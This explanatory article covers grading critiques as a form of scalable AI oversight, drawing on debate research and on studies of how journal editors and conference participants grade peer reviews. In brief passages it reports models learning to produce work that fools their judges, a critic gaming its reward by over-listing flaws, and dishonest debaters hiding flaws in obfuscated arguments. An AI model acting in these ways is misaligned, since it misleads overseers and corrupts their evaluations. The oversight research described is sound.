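# Grading Critiques Instead of Answers as a Way to Oversee AI

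## What it means to grade a critique, and why it might be easier

Grading critiques is a proposed way to supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose work is too hard for a person to judge directly. The AI produces an answer, such as a summary, a program, a mathematical proof or a scientific paper. A critic, who may be a person or another AI, writes a critique that names the answer's flaws and may include an overall score. The supervisor then judges the critique instead of the answer. Researchers call this meta-evaluation, meta-judging or meta-verification. They consider it a form of scalable oversight, which aims to keep human supervision reliable when AI output becomes too difficult or too plentiful to check.

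The need to grade critiques comes from how developers train language models. People score or compare a model's answers, developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Often an AI judge now supplies the scores instead. Either way, training rewards whatever the judges approve, which matches what is correct only if the judges notice mistakes. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that nobody spots every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. A model trained this way may learn to produce work that looks good but contains the errors its judges miss.

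This gets worse as models improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 answer-writing models with 15 checking models. The checkers accepted right answers at a high rate regardless of which model wrote them, but they had more trouble rejecting wrong answers from stronger models. Stronger models make fewer of the surface errors, such as self-contradictions, that reveal a wrong answer. AI judges also score generously. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models scored responses one at a time without a reference answer. The better response of a pair often got more than 8 out of 10, and the worse one got only slightly less.

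### Answer, critique, grade

Suppose an AI's answer is a two-page proof that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n. The formula gives primes for every n from 0 to 39, so a reader who tries a few small values will find nothing wrong. A critic then writes a critique, which says that the theorem is false because the formula gives 41 × 41 at n = 40. The grader calculates that 40² + 40 + 41 and 41 × 41 both equal 1,681, and grades the critique as correct. This takes a minute, and the grader doesn't need to know number theory or read the proof.

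Other critiques of the same proof would take more work to grade. If the critic objects that line 9 divides by something that might be zero, the grader has to check line 9. The line divides by n + 1, which is never zero here, so the grader records a false alarm, meaning a flaw that the critique names but the answer does not have. If the critic mentions only a misprint in line 3, the critique is accurate but nearly worthless, because it leaves out the real flaw (an omission). If the critic writes that the proof is fine, the grader has no specific line to look up and must check the whole proof, which is the work the critique was supposed to save.

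*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), an early paper on this question, describes three levels of task. People can do some tasks themselves. They can't do others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can judge the result. At the third level, answers may have flaws too subtle for a person to detect, so a system that points out flaws as well as answering might help. But these criticisms might have flaws of their own, as might any criticisms of them, and so on. The paper therefore proposes letting two AIs argue until they reach a statement that a person can judge.

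### Why the critique might be easier to judge

A critique is usually shorter than the answer. It points to a specific part of the answer and consists of claims that a grader can check one at a time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how far this can narrow a question. One AI submits a large set of code changes. A second AI, reviewing them, claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can now settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the code.

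Complexity theory models this by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm H. Working alone, H can handle only problems that are quick to solve. If someone shows it a proposed answer x to a question q, it can handle problems whose solutions are quick to check, the class known as NP. An opponent can then raise an objection y. The answer is right if some x survives every possible y, but H only has to evaluate the best y the opponent could find. Irving and colleagues show that with more turns of argument, the same judge can handle more problems, up to the very large class PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) adds that the number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. These results assume that both sides argue as well as possible, and Irving and colleagues call the complexity classes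 only analogies.

Grading critiques relies on the principle that checking work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave examples in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve hours of reviewers' time to assess. Two committees given the same paper agreed on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

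Language models show the same gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact as true before they could supply it unprompted. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from a computational one, between finding a solution and checking it, and an aesthetic one, between writing a great sonnet and recognising one. There is no objective measure of success in the aesthetic case, and critiques of summaries and scientific papers often rest on judgements of that kind. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to tell right responses from wrong ones without becoming much more likely to produce the right ones.

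Some of the evidence that checking is easier than solving is weaker than it looks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems and then checked their own solutions step by step. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had got right. But a checker can match the solver's score without checking anything, because if it approves every step, it will agree with the human markers on exactly the steps that were right. Davidson and colleagues guard against this by subtracting the score a checker would earn by always giving the more likely verdict.

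Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) extend the principle to critiques in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. A critique is also something produced, so checking one should be easier than writing one. With a long proof, for example, the critic has already picked out the steps that matter. (They also conjecture that each further level, such as a critique of a critique of a critique, is easier again.) By this argument, grading a critique is easier than grading an answer if grading the answer means searching for its flaws, which is the work of writing a critique. The grader of the critique only has to confirm the flaws the critic named, but would still have to search for any the critic missed.

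### When the grader cannot judge the answer

One objection is that a grader who does not understand an answer well enough to judge it may not understand a criticism of it either.

A short, specific critique can still be hard to grade. An early version of the paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem, because a definition limited how much certain conditional probabilities could change when it should have limited the marginal ones. Three of the authors found the mistake and fixed it. Their critique fits in one sentence and points to an exact place, but almost nobody could grade it, because seeing that it is right takes about as much knowledge as checking the theorem. The critique of the prime-number proof was also short, but it came with a counterexample, so grading it depends less on the reader's expertise.

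Sometimes the critic has no evidence to offer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the obfuscated arguments problem, which turned up in earlier experiments with debate. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent cannot find the false one, even when both sides know that a flaw exists somewhere. The honest critic can only say that something is wrong. Leike gives the example of an AI that asserts a number is prime, where refuting the claim would mean finding a divisor. He replies that the critic can point to the missing evidence and the supervisor can reject the answer. This is safe, but it also rejects correct answers that nobody can justify. Leike also grants that answers built to deceive are harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. When code may be malicious and so cannot be run first, he adds, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding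 the hidden flaw.

A grader's false beliefs cause a different problem. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the official answer to a question with an incorrect one and asked AI judges to grade by it. The judges graded much less reliably because they fell back on what they already believed. Their beliefs were right in this case, but a judge with a false belief would resist a true correction in the same way and record it as a false alarm. Davidson and colleagues found that models retrained on a changed fact confirmed the new version but also kept confirming the old one. A grader with this flaw would approve both an answer and the critique that contradicts it.

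How much the grader needs to know seems to vary with the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family caught errors as well as a much stronger model, but the stronger model did better on open-ended trivia questions.

Giving the grader a reference critique, meaning a trusted critique of the same answer, helps a good deal. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled 49 AI-written critiques as sound or unsound by hand, then tested whether a model could reproduce the labels. GPT-5 mini matched the hand labels 49% of the time when asked directly whether each critique was right, and 86% of the time when it compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique. The sample is small, and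 the method requires someone who can judge the answer to write the human critique.

### Precision, recall and F1

An overall mark for a critique mixes up two failings, false alarms and omissions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, gave an early method for measuring them apart, which they named MetaCritique. GPT-4, then a leading model, splits a critique into its smallest self-contained statements, or atomic claims. It labels each claim true or false with the help of a reference answer, and the share of true claims is the critique's precision. It then splits a reference critique in the same way and asks which of those claims the critique under test also contains. That share is its recall. Applied to flaws, the definitions are:

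- precision = real flaws named ÷ all flaws named
- recall = real flaws named ÷ all real flaws in the answer
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, which stays low if either of them is low.

Suppose an answer has five real flaws and a critique names four flaws, three of them real. The critique's precision is 3/4, or 0.75, its recall is 3/5, or 0.60, and its F1 is 0.67. A grader who carefully checks each of the four named flaws can work out the precision but not the recall, because the critique doesn't show how many flaws the answer has. To find the recall, the grader would have to search the answer for other flaws or have a list of its flaws.

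The gap matters most when developers use the grades to train the critic. Here is the same answer with three different critics:

| What the critic does | Flaws named | Real flaws among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names what it finds | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Names one safe flaw | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Names everything that could be wrong | 40 | 5 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

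A critic can earn a high reward by reporting one undeniable misprint and stopping if only precision counts, or by listing forty suspicions if only recall counts. The second problem arose when Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for covering the points in human critiques. The model learned to write too many criticisms, and its benchmark scores fell as its reward rose.

Sun and colleagues' results show why a single number would mislead. Critiques by human annotators scored 83% on precision and 61% on recall, while those of the older model GPT-3.5 scored 81% and 64%. The human critiques were short, with about three claims each, against seven in the reference critiques. Counting claims also matched human judgement much better than asking GPT-4 for a single score from 1 to 7. On AI-written critiques, the correlation with scores derived from human labels was 0.89 for F1 and 0.39 for the single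 score. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the human labellers worked from the same GPT-4 references and the same split into claims. It tests whether GPT-4 labels claims as people do, but not whether the reference critiques contained the answers' real flaws. A critic is not penalised for missing a flaw that GPT-4 also missed when writing the reference.

Lists of known errors avoid this, and scores on them can be low. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) matched AI reviews against the known errors in 30 pieces of work, about five errors in each. A reviewer working in a fresh session named 4.5 flaws per piece, of which 1.4 matched a known error. Average precision was 32% and average recall was 27%. The matching used line position and shared words, so a real flaw missing from the list would have counted as a false alarm.

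In all these counts, a fatal error adds no more than a misprint. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, therefore reports recall separately for critical and minor flaws.

### How far graders agree

When no list of flaws exists, researchers usually check instead whether independent graders give the same critique the same grade. The simplest measure of this inter-rater agreement is percent agreement, the share of items on which two graders match. Percent agreement can easily be high by chance, since two graders who each pass 95% of critiques at random will agree on about 90% of them.

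Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade, then kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose each of the conference committees in Leike's example accepts a quarter of the papers. By chance they would both accept 6.25% and both reject 56.25%, for a total agreement of 62.5%, so Leike's 77% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.39. *MMPCBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models notice flawed inputs, reports a similar 78% agreement between its AI judges and human annotators, but a kappa of 0.71. Those figures imply a chance agreement of only about 24%, as one would expect when graders choose among several labels rather than two.

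For grades on a scale, such as 1 to 5, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, R. It has several versions, but R is basically the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the critiques, rather than from graders disagreeing about the same critique. If R is 0.3, 30% of the variation comes from the critiques and 70% from disagreement between graders.

Averaging several graders' scores helps because their independent noise partly cancels. With k graders, the variance of the noise falls to 1/k of its original value while the differences between critiques stay the same. If a single grader has reliability R, the average therefore has reliability kR/(1 + (k − 1)R), which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. When R is 0.3, two graders give 0.46, four give 0.63 and ten give 0.81. A journal or company that can afford ten graders per critique can thus get a fairly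 stable grade even if each grader is quite unreliable.

A stable grade can still be wrong. Suppose half of that 30% reflects the critiques' quality and half reflects their length, because every grader is impressed by long critiques. R is still 0.3, and ten graders still give 0.81, but quality accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the averaged grade. With a thousand graders, the average would be almost perfectly stable, but about half of its variation would still reflect length. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that averaging the grades of a panel of AI judges cannot remove an error they share. Voting can make such an error more likely. If each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a well-disguised wrong answer, a majority of nine such judges will accept it 73% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns of this effect when AI judges have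 the same blind spots.

When two graders contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but agreement between them doesn't prove that their grades are accurate. To check accuracy, researchers need answers whose flaws they already know. One way to get these is to add errors on purpose, called planted flaws, though a critic that is good at finding them may do worse on the errors that AI systems make by themselves.

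To evaluate any attempt at grading critiques, we first need to know what the grader saw. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes the usual AI grader as receiving the question, the answer and the critique, which is enough to catch a false alarm but often too little to notice an omission. We also need to know whether independent graders agreed more than chance would predict, and whether their grades tracked flaws that were really in the answer. When the grades were used as rewards, we need to know whether critics found more of those flaws or just learned to get higher grades.

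## Editors rating referee reports at medical journals

Medical journals have graded critiques for decades. When researchers submit a paper, an editor sends it to a few outside experts, called referees or peer reviewers. Each referee writes a report on the paper's strengths and flaws, usually with a recommendation to accept, revise or reject it, and the editor decides. At some journals the editor also grades each report, mainly so that the journal knows which referees to ask again. The paper corresponds to the answer, the referee to the critic, and the editor to the grader. These editors are better placed to grade critiques than most people who supervise an AI, because they work in the field, have the whole paper, and can compare several reports on it.

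### What the grades cover

The simplest grade is a single number. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* has graded every report from 1 to 5 since about 1990. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) describes the scale. The journal defines six components of a good report, and the editor combines them into one score, where 3 means satisfactory, 4 superior and 5 outstanding, or "hard to improve". The journal stops using referees who regularly get 1s and 2s. According to *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012), the score is meant to capture how useful the report is to the editor and the authors. Usefulness isn't quite the same as how many of the report's criticisms are true.

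Editors seldom gave low scores. Of 2,856 reports they graded between 2002 and 2005, 68% got a 4 or 5 and fewer than 7% got a 1 or 2. Some of the high scores were probably deserved, since the journal had already dropped its worst referees. But Love, Messman and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation*, also found scores clustered around 4 at another emergency medicine journal and suspected leniency.

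A single score also doesn't show what the editor liked about a report. The Review Quality Instrument, which Susan van Rooyen, Nick Black and Fiona Godlee published in 1999, splits the grade into eight questions, each scored from 1 to 5. The table follows the version that Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues (2015) reprint in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports*, a study of author-suggested referees. The last column, which is not part of the instrument, shows what a grader would need to answer each question properly.

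| Did the referee… | A score of 5 means | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. discuss the importance of the research question? | Discussed extensively | The report |
| 2. discuss the paper's originality? | Discussed extensively, with references | The report |
| 3. clearly identify the strengths and weaknesses of the method? | Comprehensive | The paper, to know whether the weaknesses are real and whether any are missing |
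| 4. make specific, useful comments on the writing, tables and figures? | Extensive | The report for "specific", the paper for "useful" |
| 5. make constructive comments? | Very constructive | The report |
| 6. support the comments with examples from the paper? | All substantiated | The paper, to know whether the examples are accurate |
| 7. comment on the authors' interpretation of the results? | Discussed extensively | The report |
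| 8. keep a civil tone? | Courteous | The report |

(Editors at *The BMJ*, a general medical journal, use a version in which the eighth question asks for the overall quality of the report.)

A grader can answer five of the eight questions from the report alone, and can give a plausible score on the other three without opening the paper. Suppose a referee complains that a clinical trial never explains how patients were assigned to treatments, and quotes a vague sentence from the methods section. The next page of the paper explains the assignment in full. The complaint is wrong, but it looks like a weakness of the method (question 3) backed by an example (question 6), and a grader who doesn't read that page will give credit for both. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that the instrument measures how detailed and thorough a report is, but not whether its criticism is valid or whether the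 referee recognised the paper's flaws, because judging that would take specialist knowledge.

Superchi, Hren and colleagues (2020) later ran into the same difficulty in *Development of ARCADIA*, when they tried to build a better checklist for grading referee reports. They had found 24 existing tools, none of which defined a good report. They drew up 20 candidate items and asked 446 biomedical editors and authors how important each one was. Editors and authors put "knowledgeability", whether the referee knows the paper's content and understands it correctly, among the three most important, along with fairness and comments on the quality of the methods. The steering committee left it out of the final checklist because they decided it was too hard to assess, since everyone who used the tool would have to be competent to judge the referee's expertise.

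The ARCADIA checklist has 14 items. Eleven ask whether the referee commented on a topic, such as the statistical methods, the study's limitations or the availability of its data. The other three ask whether the comments were clear, constructive and objective. A referee who says that badly flawed statistics are fine still gets credit for commenting on them. Some survey respondents worried about short reports that name only the fatal flaw in a hopeless paper. Superchi and colleagues dropped "detailed and thorough" as an item partly for that reason, but such a report would still get no credit on most of the topic items. They had not yet validated the checklist when they published it.

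### What a correlation of 0.44 measures

Editors' grades may still be useful, because editors have the paper and an overall score lets them mark down a report they think is wrong. Callaham, Baxt and colleagues (1998) tested how well such scores work, using the 1 to 5 scale. Over three and a half years, they collected grades for 4,161 reports by 395 referees on 973 manuscripts. The intraclass correlation was 0.44 for the referee, 0.24 for the editor and 0.12 for the manuscript.

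The 0.44 correlation compares the grades that the same referee received for reports on different papers. It would be high if one referee's reports kept getting 4s and 5s while another's kept getting 2s and 3s. Measuring agreement between editors would require comparing two editors' grades for the same report, which none of the three correlations does.

The 0.24 for the editor measures how similar one editor's grades are across different referees and papers, so it reflects that some editors are generous and others strict. It could be mistaken for a measure of agreement even more easily, but a high value would be bad because it would mean that grades depend heavily on which editor gives them. The 0.12 for the manuscript measures how similar the grades are for different reports on the same paper. Some papers may be easier to review well, which would make those grades more similar.

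Callaham and colleagues may have understated the referee's share of the variance in grades. They write that a correlation of 0.44 means that 20% of the variance was due to the referee, but an intraclass correlation is normally already a share of variance, which would make it 44%. They may have squared 0.44, which gives 0.19, as if it were an ordinary correlation. Callaham and Joseph Waeckerle found a similar correlation of 0.41 in an earlier analysis of 2,220 reports, presented in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*. They took it to mean that the referee explained 41% of the variance left after allowing for editor and manuscript.

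The difference isn't crucial for the journal, because its referees wrote about ten reports each. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average of ten grades has a reliability of 0.89 if a single grade has 0.44, and 0.71 if a single grade has 0.20. Either is enough to sort good referees from bad ones. The same approach might work for choosing between two AI critics, since a developer can average grades over as many critiques as it likes. It is much less help to someone who has one critique and wants to know whether to believe it.

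Callaham and colleagues also found that a journal could not replace the grading with figures it already had. A referee's average grade correlated at −0.34 with how often the referee recommended acceptance and at only 0.26 with how often the recommendation matched the editor's decision.

### Grades and planted flaws

To test whether the grades tracked real flaws, Callaham and colleagues used a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Among the 124 referees who reviewed it, a referee's average grade correlated with the number of flaws reported (r = 0.53). Highly rated referees reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

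This is good evidence that people can grade critics usefully without being given a list of flaws. A correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28% of the variation in flaws found, but the true link is probably stronger, because one manuscript is a noisy test of a referee. However, the study tests whether editors recognise good referees, not whether they can tell which of two reports on the same paper is right. It also counts only the flaws that referees found, so false alarms would not have lowered a referee's score. Careful referees also tend to write more, so some of the correlation might come from editors preferring long reports, as graders at machine-learning conferences do.

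A high grade is also a poor measure of how much a report leaves out. In another study from 1998, Baxt and colleagues planted 10 major and 13 minor flaws in a fictitious manuscript, and the referees missed two thirds of the major ones. Suppose the highly rated referees found twice as many of these as the poorly rated ones did, as in the study of editors' grades. With an overall average of about 3.3, the good referees would have found roughly 4.4 and the bad ones 2.2. An editor would rightly prefer a report that identified four major flaws to one that identified two. The better report might well deserve a 5 on a scale where 5 means "hard to improve", but it would still omit more than half of the major flaws.

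Results at *The BMJ* were very similar. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial of referee training there that measured how many errors referees found in doctored papers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes the papers as three published clinical trials, with identifying details removed and nine major errors added to each. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on the failings of peer review, between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper, and the average number of errors they found ranged from 2.6 to 3.0. On the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9, so even a referee one standard deviation above average found only about half the errors.

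Editors at these journals could tell that a report on an ordinary submission had missed a flaw only if another referee had named the flaw or they had spotted it themselves. If the editor and every referee missed it, the best report looked complete.

### How far editors agree with each other

Several groups have had two people grade the same report. Some measured agreement with an intraclass correlation and others with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a 3 and a 4 as closer than a 1 and a 5. With the most common weights, kappa is close to an intraclass correlation for a single grader, so the results can be roughly compared.

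Kowalczuk and colleagues had two senior members of a publisher's editorial staff, neither of whom had handled the papers, grade 800 reports with the Review Quality Instrument. In *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course on review quality* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026), pairs of editors at *The BMJ* gave reports an overall score from 1 to 5. Love and colleagues wrote a description for each point of a 1 to 5 scale, with 5 for a report good enough to stand alone as the final evaluation of the paper. A senior editor and one of three associate editors then graded 90 reports without seeing each other's scores. A pilot study at a radiology journal by Feurer and colleagues (1994) used seven items whose scores added up to a total from 0 to 14. *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports* (Superchi, González and colleagues, 2019) lists its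 result alongside those of other tools.

The natural comparison is with how much referees agree about the papers themselves. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (Kravitz, Franks and colleagues, 2010) examined 5,881 reports on 2,264 manuscripts at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) looked more closely at one year of submissions to the same journal, so the two studies' results are not independent.

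| Source | What people graded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kowalczuk and colleagues | Reports, on eight questions | Weighted kappa around 0.4 or higher |
| Rohmann and colleagues | Reports, overall score | Weighted kappa 0.49 to 0.53 |
| Love and colleagues | Reports, overall score | Intraclass correlation 0.795 for the average of two editors |
| Feurer and colleagues | Reports, sum of seven items | Intraclass correlation 0.84 |
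| Kravitz and colleagues | Papers, reject or not | Kappa 0.11 |
| Jackson and colleagues | Papers, recommendation | Weighted kappa 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Jackson and colleagues | Papers, average quality score | Intraclass correlation 0.09 to 0.13 |

Love and colleagues' reliability of 0.795 is much higher than the kappas above, partly because it applies to the average of two editors' scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single editor's reliability would be about 0.66, which is still high. Exact agreement was fairly modest. The two editors gave the same score to 38% of the reports, differed by one point on 48%, and differed by two or more on 14%. They mostly ranked the reports in the same order (the rank correlation was 0.70) but didn't agree on what each score meant. Similar rankings may be enough for someone who only needs to know which of two critiques is better, but a rule such as "accept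 any critique that scores at least 4" would be less reliable.

These editors also stopped after 14 manuscripts to compare scores and reword the scale's descriptions, and they kept discussing the scale afterwards. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that discussion helped at one of their three journals, where the graders settled beforehand what each score meant. Agreement between the graders rose on six of the eight questions but stayed moderate. The remaining disagreement could change a conclusion. When the researchers compared a journal with signed reports to one with anonymous reports, the signed reports scored 5% higher, but the difference was statistically significant in one grader's scores (p = 0.02) and not in the other's (p = 0.39).

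Even the lower figures for grading reports are several times those for grading papers. At the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, recommendations depended more on the referee than on the paper, with an intraclass correlation of 0.23 for reports by the same referee and 0.17 for reports on the same paper. Kravitz and colleagues calculated that it would take 18 referees per paper to bring the reliability of an average recommendation to about 0.8. They suggested that journals might stop asking for recommendations and ask referees only for strengths, weaknesses and improvements.

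Editors agree about critiques more than referees agree about answers, as one would expect if grading a critique is easier. But the comparison is between different people at different journals doing different tasks. Editors often pick referees for their different expertise, so a statistician and a clinician may each see a different problem in the same paper, while two editors at one journal share a set of standards. The *Journal of General Internal Medicine* also rejected or set aside most submissions before any referee saw them, and it is harder to agree on the ranking of papers that are all reasonably good. Some of the extra agreement on critiques probably comes from easy questions, such as whether a report is courteous or mentions the study's originality, which have little to do with whether the flaws it describes are real.

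Agreement might also come from a shared opinion of the paper. In Love and colleagues' study, the referee's recommendation matched the journal's decision for 4 of the 17 reports with the lowest scores and for all 7 with the highest. Love and colleagues treat this as evidence for the scale, since a good report ought to inform the decision. But the editors who scored the reports also made the decisions, so the same pattern could have arisen if they misjudged papers and marked down the referees who were right. The correlation of 0.26 in the 1998 study suggests that editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* didn't often do this, or at least that a referee could often disagree with them and still get a good grade.

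Jackson and colleagues roughly checked how well editors use the critiques they receive. They counted a decision as right if the journal accepted a paper that later got more citations than average, or rejected one that did not. By this measure the journal was right about 71% of 507 submissions. They call this fairly accurate, but a journal that rejected everything would have scored 67%, because two thirds of the submissions never reached the average. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and the editors did better than chance at picking papers that people would cite. But even after reading two or three expert critiques of each paper, they were not very good at judging it.

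### Whether the grades made referees better

The journals' grades were useful for choosing referees. Callaham and Tercier surveyed 306 referees about their academic rank, statistical training, grants and other experience, and tried to predict from the answers which reports editors would grade highly. The predictions were barely better than guessing (0.52 and 0.53 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5). Editors therefore can't pick good referees from their CVs and have to look at the quality of their critiques.

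Using grades to teach referees has worked much less well. *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* (Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher, 2002) reports two randomised trials at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. All the referees received the other referees' reports and the editor's decision letter, and half also received written feedback on their own reports. The first trial gave brief feedback to referees with a median grade of 3 or lower. Over 182 reports, the grades of referees who got feedback fell by 0.13 points on average, while the others' grades rose by 0.16. The second trial gave fuller, more encouraging feedback to referees with a median grade of 4 or lower. Over 324 reports, grades rose by 0.06 with feedback and by 0.12 without it. The first trial was large enough to detect a gain of one point and the second a gain of half a point, so they could have missed a small benefit,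 but neither showed any sign of one.

Houry and colleagues paired new referees with experienced ones from the journal's list of its top 50, and asked each pair to discuss the new referee's first three reports by email or telephone. The 24 referees with mentors averaged 3.5 on those reports, and the 22 without averaged 3.4. Both groups' grades declined over time. The mentoring was light, since the pairs were in touch between two and three times on average and nobody had trained the mentors. Houry and colleagues think that learning to write good reports takes prompt, detailed feedback and a quick chance to try again, which journals don't provide.

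A referee who gets a 3 from an editor learns that the report was mediocre but not which flaw it missed. The editor can point out that flaw only after finding it some other way. Referees in the trial of fuller feedback also had little practice, writing only three or four reports each over nearly two years. An AI critic can get thousands of grades in training, which fixes the shortage of practice, but it still can't learn from a grade which flaws it missed.

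Only Schroter and colleagues' trial looked at planted errors as well as grades. They randomly assigned referees at *The BMJ* to a workshop, a self-taught training package or no training. According to Houry and colleagues, referees given the self-taught package found slightly more errors, but the gain had disappeared after six months. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016), a review of the randomised trials, concluded that training had not improved the quality of referees' reports. Adding a statistician to the referees did improve the final papers, which suggests that it was easier to bring in a critic who could already see a certain kind of flaw than to teach the existing referees to see it.

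Longer training may work better. Rohmann and colleagues studied 80 doctoral students who took an 18-week course with 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops. In the workshops, small groups reviewed papers under consideration at *The BMJ* with an experienced mentor. Each student also reviewed one paper alone before the course and another after it. Two editors graded the reports without knowing which came first. The average grade rose from 3.47 to 3.83, with 46 students improving, 18 staying level and 14 getting worse.

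The gain of 0.36 is just short of the 0.4 points that earlier researchers treated as large enough to matter to an editor, although the median rose by 0.5. There was no control group, so some of the students might have improved anyway. They also still scored lower than the journal's usual referees, 30% of whom got a 5 from the editor handling the paper, compared with 6% of the students. The students' confidence in their reviewing rose much more than their grades, from 2.5 to 3.9 out of 5, and the median length of their reports rose from 666 words to 784. Rohmann and colleagues did not plant errors in the papers, so the higher grades could mean that the students found more real flaws, or that they learned what editors like to see in a report.

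## Reviewers and authors rating reviews at machine-learning conferences

A medical journal has a few editors who grade reports as part of their job. A machine-learning conference handles far more papers in a few months and relies mostly on volunteers. NeurIPS received 9,634 papers in 2022. It had 10,406 reviewers, who write the critiques, and 824 meta-reviewers, who each handle several papers and recommend whether to accept them.

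Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, asked people at that conference to grade the reviews. They recruited 7,740 volunteers, who gave 24,638 grades to 9,870 reviews. There were four kinds of grader:

| Grader | Number | Whose reviews they graded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-reviewers | 493 | Reviews of one paper they were handling |
| Reviewers | 2,395 | Other people's reviews of one paper they had reviewed |
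| Authors | 3,429 | Reviews of up to two of their own papers |
| External reviewers | 1,423 | Reviews of one paper in their field that they had not handled |

Every grader had the paper as well as the review. They graded after the authors had seen the reviews but before anyone knew which papers the conference would accept.

On Goldberg and colleagues' questionnaire, graders gave each review an overall score from 1 to 7. A 1 meant the review was dismissive or could apply to any paper, a 4 meant it was acceptable but nothing in it stood out, and a 7 meant it substantially improved the paper or supplied a fact crucial to the decision. On separate five-point scales, graders also rated how far they agreed that the review showed an adequate understanding of the paper, covered all the required aspects, supported its judgements well, and gave constructive feedback.

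Graders have more to check with this form than with the Review Quality Instrument, because under the notes on support, a review's objective arguments should be correct. But the form has no question about omissions. "Coverage" means that the review comments on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and on its strengths and weaknesses, so a review that calls a paper sound still covers soundness even if the paper's main theorem is false.

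Goldberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features of a review changed its grade, and whether graders agreed with each other. They planted no errors in the papers, so they could not check the grades against known flaws.

### Padded reviews

To test the effect of length, the researchers picked ten papers, took one review of each at random, and wrote a longer version by hand that contained no new criticism. They copied in the paper's abstract, repeated the summary in later sections, opened each section by announcing what it would contain, and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as sentences. Where one reviewer had introduced a complaint with the words "Training efficiency", the longer version read "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency." The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

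They then randomly assigned 458 external reviewers to grade either the original or the padded version of one review. About 23 people graded each version, and none knew the experiment was about length. The average overall score was 3.73 for the originals and 4.29 for the padded versions. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen grade for a padded review is higher than one for the original, with ties split evenly. It would be 50% if padding had no effect.

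| Grade | Rise with padding | Chance that the padded version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (7-point scale) | 0.56 | 64% |
| Coverage (5-point scale) | 0.83 | 71% |
| Constructiveness (5-point scale) | 0.37 | 60% |
| Support (5-point scale) | 0.31 | 59% |
| Understanding (5-point scale) | 0.25 | 57% |

Coverage scores may have risen the most because of how Goldberg and colleagues padded the reviews. The original reviewer had ticked a box to rate the paper's soundness, and the padded text repeated that rating in words, so a grader looking for a comment on soundness would now find one. The rise in understanding scores is harder to justify, because a reviewer can copy an abstract without understanding the paper.

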